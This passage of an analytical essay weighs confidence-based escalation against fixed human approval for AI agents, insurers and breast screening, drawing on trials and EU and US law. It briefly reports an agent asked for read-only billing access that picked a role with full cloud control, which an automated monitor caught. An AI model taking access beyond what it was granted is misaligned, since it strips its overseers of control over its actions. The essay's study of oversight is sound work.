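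The car did what a good escalation rule requires when it stopped, flagged the right uncertainty and requested help before moving. After receiving the wrong answer, it left a safe position. It could have rejected the answer, but a car requests help when its own assessment is weak, which is also when it is least able to detect a bad answer. This weakens the assurance, given by all seven companies that the Senator's office questioned, that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

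Reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases depends partly on what they know when a case arrives. Under selective escalation, they come to a case without knowing its history. They also stop seeing ordinary cases, which give them a sense of what is normal and keep their skills in use. Nobody judges the cases the system decides itself, so the organisation can't count the misses among them.

### Joining a case halfway

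*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms and cockpits, described the problem of missing history long before AI agents. It explains that people who run a plant by hand keep predictions and earlier decisions about it in their heads, and that this knowledge takes time to build. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly must decide with very little of this knowledge.

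Research on partly automated cars describes the same difficulty. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers have to regain awareness of the situation and interpret the car's request before they can take over safely. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which surrounding traffic made takeovers slower and worse, while giving drivers a spoken task beforehand didn't slow them. The amount drivers had to take in seems to have affected takeovers more than the distraction did.

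Remote workers start with even less context. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described an operator who waits for a notification and only then assesses the situation. Waymo says that its remote workers don't monitor cars continuously. To catch up, they can use live camera feeds, a 3D view of what the car perceives, and the ability to rewind, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024).

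A developer who approved an agent's first 97 actions has had the chance to follow the work, unlike a colleague who receives only the 98th from a shared queue. Having the colleague catch up makes each review more expensive, but the expense is easy to justify. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 actions reach a reviewer, including four of the five that would each do $10,000 of damage. If catching up raises the cost of a review from $2 to $40, the 30 reviews cost $1,140 more. Each percentage point added to the share of those four harmful actions that reviewers stop is worth $400, so catching up pays for itself if it adds about three points. A company that rewards reviewers for clearing the queue quickly probably loses more to missed harmful actions than it saves on reviews.

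### What to put in a handover message

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways for remote workers to guide cars through road works. Based on research by Tener and Lanir, it requires the interface to emphasise the reason for the takeover, describe the road and suggest what to do. The paper also reports that an interface for public transport drew suggestions for improvement because it showed too much information, so a designer can't simply include everything.

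The question in Austin was brief, but it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. Separate questions would at least have revealed which of the two the worker had got wrong. (The NTSB quotes only the question, so the worker's screen may have shown more.)

For the customer database in the earlier example, the message "Delete the leftover test database?" would pass the agent's mistake on to the reviewer as a fact. A more useful message would contain:

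- the developer's original request and the exact name and location of the database
- facts that the software looked up itself, such as 40,000 customer records and a last change two minutes ago
- whether anyone has tested a backup
- why the system escalated the case
- what will happen if nobody answers, which for a deletion should be nothing

The reviewer also needs a way to answer "I can't tell", because a forced choice between yes and no can lead an unsure reviewer to approve. Displaying consequences helped people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The other items follow from how the mistake arises and still need testing.

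### Whether to show the model's answer

A handover message can also include the model's best guess. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this on 198 people, who judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that its guess was right on half. Each person saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions. The table shows the share of correct judgements. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages reported in the paper.

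| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Message says that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| No such message | 58.4% | about 56.5% |

Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, perhaps because they expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing them the model's guess reduced their accuracy overall. Without the deferral message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points to 41.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. People followed the model more often when they were unsure.

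These two effects imply a break-even point. If the model is right on a share *a* of the escalated cases, showing its guess improves average accuracy when

$$5.1\,a > 8.7\,(1-a)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > 63\%$$

Across all the photographs the system deferred, the model was right 57.7% of the time, so hiding its guess would still have been slightly better. An agent's escalated actions may be right 90% of the time. At that rate, showing reviewers the agent's view would raise average accuracy by 3.7 points, but they would miss more of the wrong actions, which the review is meant to catch.

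The experiment also suggests that r, the share of wrong actions a reviewer stops, may be lower on escalated cases. When people couldn't see the model's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, so they were guessing where the model needed help. Volunteers in the original Serengeti project were about 96% accurate across ordinary photographs. The two groups were different people, but the gap is large enough that no organisation should assume its reviewers will do as well on escalated cases as they did at a fixed approval gate.

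Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when told that the AI had deferred, but the other effects differed somewhat. There is also an argument for giving reviewers more help. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) cite Banerjee and colleagues' concern that a deferring model gives the expert no assistance on the hard cases.

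One compromise is to delay showing the model's view. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes Ma and colleagues' method, which compares the person's likely accuracy on a case with the AI's confidence. When the person is more likely to be right, the system either shows only the AI's explanation or withholds its recommendation until the person has made an independent judgement. An approval prompt has to show the proposed action, but the reviewer could answer a question about what the database contains before seeing the agent's reasons for deleting it. Anthropic already withholds such reasons from its classifier, and human reviewers may need the same protection.

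### When the escalated cases look alike

Pesenti and colleagues tested another way routing can affect judgement. They had 226 people sort 150 galaxy pictures, which a model had deferred, into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each kind. For the other two groups, 90% of the pictures were of one kind.

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. They were right on 72% of smooth galaxies when the set was balanced, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the others, but the overall difference between groups was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that after a long run of identical answers, people felt that a different one was due. In the two skewed groups, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run.

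Searches for rare targets usually produce the opposite result, but that effect often depends on feedback, which the galaxy sorters never received. A reviewer who has approved 40 harmless commands in a row might therefore start rejecting good ones or stop looking for bad ones, depending on what they learn about their earlier decisions. Even the rare galaxies made up 10% of the set, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when one request in a thousand is harmful.

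Deferral changes how common a condition is among the cases people review. On a set of chest X-rays in which about 3% of the training images had a collapsed lung, three routing methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with the condition and about 10% of all images. If the test images had the same mix, the condition would appear in roughly 12–16% of the cases that reached a person. A higher share of real problems is useful, but a reviewer who doesn't know about it may judge cases with the wrong expectations. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, though they didn't test whether this helps.

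### Ordinary cases and fading skill

Some problems are visible only to someone who knows what usually happens. If the names of a company's test databases all start with "tmp", a developer who approves deletions each week will notice a request to delete a database whose name doesn't. A reviewer who sees only two unusual deletions a year has no such pattern to compare them with.

Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people rarely use them, so an experienced operator who has only watched an automated process may have become inexperienced. Yet the operator needs more skill than usual when the automation hands over control, because something is probably wrong. Frequent alarms at least provide practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may therefore require the most investment in training, because they rarely need anyone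 to step in. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the AI reviewer removed nearly all the interruptions that would have given people this practice.

Recent evidence on such skill loss, or deskilling, is suggestive but thin. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

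A randomised experiment avoids the first of these problems. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, and about half of the people had AI help. The help improved their results, but after the researchers removed it, that group solved 71% of the last three problems, fewer than the group that had worked alone throughout. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that novice programmers with access to AI understood code less well and were worse at debugging. Their study had 52 participants and concerns people who never acquired a skill, so restoring old habits wouldn't help them.

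*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence for deskilling "nascent" and proposes a definition that would make it measurable. By this definition, deskilling has occurred if people who have had AI help for some time make worse decisions without it than they would have made if they had never had it. Comparing the same doctors before and after they receive AI help can't establish this, because other things change in the meantime, so a study needs a comparable group that never received the help.

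All of these studies concern people who do a task with AI help. Reviewers of escalated cases work on fewer and harder cases, perhaps without help, which could preserve more skill than constant assistance does. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, skill depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked the AI. By the same reasoning, people who approve every AI decision by reflex get very little practice, so they would lose little of it by seeing only escalated cases.

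The obvious remedy is to restore the practice, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) recommends for medical training. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. That matters less when reviewers ought to distrust the agent, but an organisation that plants fake dangerous requests should still tell its reviewers that it does so.

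### Cases without a verdict

When escalation replaces fixed human approval, nobody records errors in the cases the system keeps unless someone notices the damage. For example, people will notice if the system deletes a customer database, but they may not notice if it copies the database to a stranger's server.

Leitão and colleagues point out that the missing human decisions also prevent the system from keeping up with change. Fraudsters adapt to whatever a detection system catches, and human analysts change how they decide. Updating the system requires recent cases with human decisions, but while it runs, humans decide only the purchases it defers, which are unlike the rest. Its last representative data therefore becomes more outdated over time, which also weakens any conformal guarantee.

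One partial remedy is to fill in missing verdicts where experts have consistently agreed on similar cases. This can work for routine purchases or file edits, but it can't reveal a confident mistake of a kind no expert has yet examined.

### How much a random audit can find

The direct remedy is to send people a random sample of the actions that the system didn't escalate. If a share q of these actions is harmful and an auditor recognises a share r of the harmful ones, the chance that m audits find nothing is

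$$(1-q\,r)^m$$

Suppose one in 1,000 unescalated actions is harmful. Even a perfect auditor who checks 300 of them will find no harmful ones about 74% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. The other columns use the rates at which people stopped bad actions in Yan's experiment and in Anthropic's.

| Actions audited | Nothing found, perfect auditor | Nothing found, r = 59.6% | Nothing found, r = 13.6% |
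|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 84% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 55% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 17% | 67% |

Even with a perfect auditor, a clean audit of 300 actions rules out, at 95% confidence, only a harm rate above about 1%, ten times the true rate in this example. Auditing 3,000 would usually find at least one harmful action, but that is a lot of work. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the 10,000 actions reached a person. Auditing even 300 would take a hundred times as many reviews, and more than 40% as many as manual approval.

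Auditors may judge actions better than reviewers who approve them in advance, because auditors can see what happened next. A command that looked harmless beforehand is easier to judge once it has deleted records. But an audit after the fact comes too late to prevent harm from the action it examines. If a sampled action is irreversible, the system can hold it until the auditor has reviewed it, which amounts to requiring prior approval for a random fraction of actions.

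An audit finds more harmful actions when it samples more heavily from the kinds of action where harm is more common. Suppose 10,000 unescalated actions include ten harmful ones, eight of them among 500 actions that are hard to undo. If a perfect auditor still checks 300 actions, but takes 250 from those 500 and 50 from the rest, the chance of finding no harmful actions is below 1%. To estimate the total number of harmful actions, the organisation counts each one found among the 500 as two and each one found among the rest as 190, because it checked one in two of the first group and one in 190 of the second.

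This works only if the designer has guessed correctly where the harm is. If all ten harmful actions were among the other 9,500, the same plan would miss all of them 95% of the time. Confident errors are likely to be in the group that looks safe, so every kind of action needs some chance of selection. If one of those 50 checks does find a harmful action, it adds 190 to the estimated total, so the estimate will be very uncertain.

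Audits also give reviewers back some of the ordinary cases they have lost, but mixing them into the escalation queue would cause two problems. In the earlier example with ten harmful actions in 10,000, Anthropic's classifier would send a person 48 cases, about 17% of them harmful. Adding 300 random audits would lower that share to about 2.4% and make real problems rare again. Reviewers would also no longer know which cases a model had deferred, and people in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues did better when they knew this. Separate audit sessions avoid both problems, and their results can give reviewers of escalated cases feedback they otherwise seldom get.

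## Trials in breast screening, where risk scores replaced a fixed second reading

A random audit only works if the auditor recognises a harmful action. Breast screening partly avoids this problem because many of the cancers that radiologists miss later cause symptoms. In tests involving hundreds of thousands of women, researchers have also used an AI risk score to decide how much human attention each image gets.

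In breast screening, the fixed check is a second reading, which, like an approval gate, applies to every case whatever its risk. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although a shortage of radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague, and they recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. A second reader doubles the work even though the vast majority of examinations are negative, as Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

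### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

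*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction. The measured reduction was 44.3% in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, and 44.2% in the full trial, where it amounted to roughly 47,000 readings.

The table combines the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with earlier results collected in *Augmentation or erosion* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026).

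| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and did little more than half the reading. The gain in sensitivity held across age groups and breast densities. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

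### Interval cancers as a count of misses

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The number of cancers found at screening can't show how many a single reader missed, because overlooked tumours go unrecorded. But a tumour that keeps growing is likely to cause symptoms however many people read the image, so interval cancers reveal some of the tumours missed in images that got less scrutiny, without anyone rereading those images.

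The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (about 82 women against 93). Chance could easily explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed only to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that goal. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but they present these counts as descriptive.

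Interval cancers are an imprecise measure of reading quality. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Swiss radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. They found nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases and classed the other 31.1% as potentially missed. If the Swedish cases were similar, the quality of reading would mainly affect fewer than a third of them. An 18% rise in all interval cancers, which the MASAI results don't rule out, could then mean a rise of nearly 60% in potentially avoidable misses. The trial's best estimate is a fall in interval cancers, but it is less conclusive about careless reading than its size suggests.

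The Swiss study also found that doctors had investigated 13.5% of the interval cancers further at the time of screening without finding the disease. In the terms used for agents, the first check escalated these cases and the reviewer then cleared them. The interval cancer count includes these misses as well as cancers that the first check did not escalate.

Sensitivity needs similar care, because it depends on both rates:

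$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening}+\text{interval cancers}}=\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\%$$

If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. The next round may have caught some of these cancers anyway, and others may never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis). *Augmentation or erosion* reports that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

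### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger German study of 461,818 women from 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, but one or both could use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this to the radiologist at first. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared, showing the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert.

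This order keeps the radiologist's judgement independent, and an alert appears only when the AI disagrees. In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 therefore led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologist had been about to miss. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also right.

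The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The alerts alone led radiologists to find about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so they could account for most of that increase. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment because the study did not assign women to groups at random. An examination joined the AI group if at least one radiologist reported it in the AI viewer, and radiologists could see whether the AI had tagged it as normal before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left the control group with a larger share of the harder cases.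 The researchers, who included staff of the company that makes the software, had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
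| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group before adjustment and 2.5% fewer after it. The researchers checked their method with simulations and with a placebo comparison, which correctly found almost no effect. But weighting can only correct for known differences, while random assignment also balances unknown ones. The paper also doesn't report interval cancers, because they take two to three years to appear.

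Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, with detection still 16.7% above the control group's. The calculation counts the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group as lost. It can't include cancers that the radiologists also missed, and they may have missed more because the tag made them less careful. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The evidence is weak, with only 45 such cancers in total and no random assignment, but it suggests that the calculation may understate the loss.

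### A trial in which no person read the low-risk images

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, applied two strategies to the examinations of the same 31,301 women (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Under the AI strategy, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and cleared those that scored 7 or below without a human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

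This is selective escalation in the full sense. Coverage was 63.6% in Córdoba but zero in MASAI, because a radiologist read every MASAI image. The table uses figures from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no person read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
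| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found only by this strategy | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with about a third as many readings. It also recalled about 220 more women, about 190 of whom did not have cancer. It therefore failed the trial's test for recall, which allowed a relative increase of 5%. Detection and recall both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture.

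Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, the software missed 11 by clearing the examinations, and radiologists using AI support missed the other 13. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by the software's maker, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, since the 54 include every cancer that only the AI strategy found.

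Two radiologists also read every woman's images under the standard strategy, so no woman depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safe to run, but it meant that interval cancers could not be used to compare the strategies. Any cancer that either strategy found was treated, so an interval cancer was one that both had missed. ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither the US clearance nor the European certificate for its software covers use without a human reader.

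### Separating the routing from the AI's help

MASAI both removed most second readings and marked suspicious areas for the remaining reader. The marks may have helped that reader find more cancers than the missing second readings would have. In the British records used to test CoDoC, double reading had a sensitivity about five percentage points higher than the first reader alone, so dropping it without adding marks could well do harm. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will look may also take more care. Separating these effects hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package, but to measure the effect of routing, a trial would need one group with routing but no marks and another with marks but no routing.

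The Córdoba figures do allow a rough separation of the effects of routing and AI support. If the software had only cleared the low-risk examinations and radiologists had read the rest in the standard way, they would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a loss of 5.6%. All 54 extra cancers were in examinations that people read with AI support. Routing therefore saved work but missed a few cancers, and reading with AI support more than made up for them.

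Clearing those examinations avoided 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed. That is worthwhile only if missing one of these cancers does less harm than the burden of 3,600 readings, or if radiologists use the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere. Ten of the 11 had been spotted by only one of the two readers in the standard strategy, so these cancers were probably subtle. Yao and Chae describe a more favourable Norwegian estimate, in which a similar use of AI could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, but it comes from stored images.

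Results also vary between programmes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a 20.5% drop in recalls with AI-assisted reading in Denmark, and says that such benefits depend on the tool and how a programme uses it. Allegretto's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that an American study with one reader per mammogram found no significant benefit from AI assistance. When researchers connected Google's system to 12 sites in Britain's health service, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed from the earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches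 world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What a similar trial of software agents would need

An approval gate on an agent usually has one reviewer, so replacing it leaves most actions with none. Córdoba is therefore a closer comparison than MASAI, which went from two readers to one. An agent may also be rating its own action, while screening software scores an image it did not produce.

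Several features of breast screening made it possible to measure misses at all, and agents lack most of them.

| Condition | Breast screening | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misses come to light | Many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years | A deleted database does; a copied one may not |
| Somebody records the outcome | Programmes document diagnoses in a standard form | Most organisations keep no such record of harm |
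| Cases are alike | Similar images and one question | Commands, systems and permissions vary widely |
| Errors are separate | Missing one woman's tumour does not cause another's | One misunderstanding can spoil hundreds of actions, and attackers adapt |
| One miss has limited reach | It harms one patient, sometimes fatally | It can destroy a whole company's records |
| The system lasts long enough to test | Two years of follow-up can still be relevant | Developers may replace the model within months |
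| A fixed check exists for comparison | Double reading | Approval gates, where they are still in use |

A large software company could quickly collect enough agent actions for a comparable trial. MASAI's comparison of interval cancers rested on about 90 events in each group of 53,000. If one agent action in 10,000 were a harmful miss, a trial would need about 900,000 actions per group to record as many. The company could also assign sessions to approval or escalation at random, which would avoid the problem that weakened PRAIM. But a trial of that size would provide little evidence about a catastrophe that happens once in ten million actions.

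A company could also copy the Córdoba design before it removes a human approval step. People would go on approving every action while the software recorded which ones it would have let through alone. If a person stopped a harmful action that the software would have let through, escalation would have missed it. The Córdoba trial could rely on radiologists who, without AI, found 198 of the 252 cancers that either strategy detected. But if reviewers stop only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a parallel run would reveal only about 14 of every 100 harmful actions that the software would have let through. The company would therefore also have to look for damage some weeks later, for example by comparing databases with their backups and checking where data had gone.

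## What approval does besides catching errors

Besides catching errors, approval can give an agent authority it lacks, settle who is responsible, keep people informed, and deter careless or improper requests. The argument for substitution left out these functions because it assumed that a gate only catches errors. A company could run escalation alongside its approval gate, find that escalation would have let through no more harm, and still lose something by removing the gate. To test whether escalation would preserve these other functions, we can assume the system is perfectly calibrated, so that misjudged confidence can't cause any loss.

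### Authority and responsibility

Anthropic reports that an agent inside the company, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. The broader role would presumably have let the person read the bills, so an agent could be rightly confident that it would work, but that confidence is not evidence that anyone had permitted it.

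A system designed to estimate the probability that its owner would agree still doesn't have the owner's consent. Similarly, a bank that is 99% sure a customer would agree to a transfer still has to ask. An AI reviewer that reads a vague remark as permission is also treating a prediction of consent as consent.

People can keep authority over decisions without approving each one, because they can delegate some decisions in advance. For example, a finance director might let an agent pay invoices of up to $500 from listed suppliers. Escalation preserves the director's authority if everything else goes to a person, however confident the agent is.

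Responsibility is harder to delegate. Arizona's *HB 2175* requires a medical director to explain and sign any refusal to authorise treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. If an insurer's software instead refused 1,000 requests by itself, with well-calibrated 99% confidence in each, it would wrongly refuse about ten patients, and nobody would have looked at their cases.

The insurer could name the person who chose the threshold. That person can defend the error rate but can't explain why a particular patient was refused. California assigns both kinds of responsibility. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), archived in AGORA, a medical director ensures that the review process complies with the law, and a named clinician is responsible for each denial. With selective escalation, someone can still answer for the process, but no person has decided the cases that aren't escalated.

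### Information and deterrence

A manager who approves every change to a shop's payment software knows what changed recently, so if payments start failing, she has some idea where to look. Under escalation she sees only the doubtful changes, and the failure may come from two changes that were each fine alone. She could learn as much from a notice after each change as from an approval prompt, provided she reads it, and the work wouldn't have to wait. Of the functions approval serves, keeping people informed is therefore the one that least requires approval in advance.

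Requiring approval can deter people from making improper requests. A hospital clerk who needs a colleague's approval to open a celebrity's medical record may decide not to ask. The requirement then prevents harm without anyone rejecting a request, so the benefit doesn't show up in the rejection rate or in the number of harmful requests approved.

In an invented example, ten of 10,000 requests are improper and a fixed approval gate stops 40% of them, so six go through. Escalation stops 70%, but improper requests rise to 30 once people know that most requests pass unseen, so nine go through. The escalation system can still be perfectly calibrated, because calibration only requires it to estimate the new rate correctly. It is uncertain how much approval deters improper requests in practice, and the effect is probably small at gates where everyone knows that the reviewer approves by reflex.

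Random checks can also deter misuse, if people know that any request might be checked and that misuse has consequences. A confidence threshold deters less, because someone who learns which requests pass can word theirs to match.

### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

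This general duty doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Selective escalation could therefore satisfy it, but only if overseers could override any decision, including those the system didn't escalate.

The article also sets a fixed approval requirement for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras with face recognition. When a system identifies someone, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, regardless of the system's confidence. The reason given in a recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match has serious consequences. The recital allows the system's operator to be one of the two. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the uses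 where a wrong match does most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

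Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract.

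The right applies to each decision individually. Suppose a bank's system decides 90% of loan applications alone and sends the rest to staff. An applicant in the 90% has received a solely automated decision, even if staff reviewed the other applications carefully. The bank therefore needs an exception for the system's entire coverage, the 90% of applicants it decides on alone.

The EU is considering changes to this article. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, says the European Commission's proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on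 Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applies.

### A gate on denials only

Several US states require a human decision only when a health insurer denies a request. California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. The law forbids AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny or modify a request, but other staff may approve one. The law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and that phrase could be read to include approvals.

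Washington's law, in force since 11 June 2026, is clearer. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows algorithms to process and approve requests, but not to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. Arizona's rule, which took effect on 1 July, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and six that already had them.

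It makes sense to treat automated approvals and denials differently because a doctor has already requested the treatment. An approval agrees with that doctor, while a denial overrules them without another clinician looking at the case. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, gave another reason in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), saying that physicians have "taken an oath to do no harm". Better calibration doesn't answer her argument, because it is about authority and responsibility.

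Suppose an insurer's software would deny 150 requests and is 99% confident in 120 of those denials. Escalation by confidence would issue those 120 without a clinician's review, and about one would be wrong. If catching errors were the only benefit of review, reviewing them would be worthwhile only if a wrongful denial did more harm than the burden of 100 reviews, even if the reviewer caught every mistake. Wrongly denying cancer treatment easily does that much harm, while wrongly denying shoe insoles may not, but these laws require a clinician for both.

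Human review also makes denials more expensive for the insurer. If a review costs $60, denying a $50 service loses money even when the denial is right. Letting software skip the review when it is confident would remove that deterrent. The drawback of requiring review only for denials is that nobody at the insurer has to check approvals, and a wrongful one may waste money or expose a patient to unnecessary treatment.

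A coding agent can safely wait if nobody answers its request to delete a database, but a patient waiting for treatment may get worse. SB 1120 generally gives insurers five business days to decide, or at most 72 hours in urgent cases. An insurer therefore needs enough clinicians to meet these deadlines, or the approval requirement will delay care.

### When approval becomes a formality

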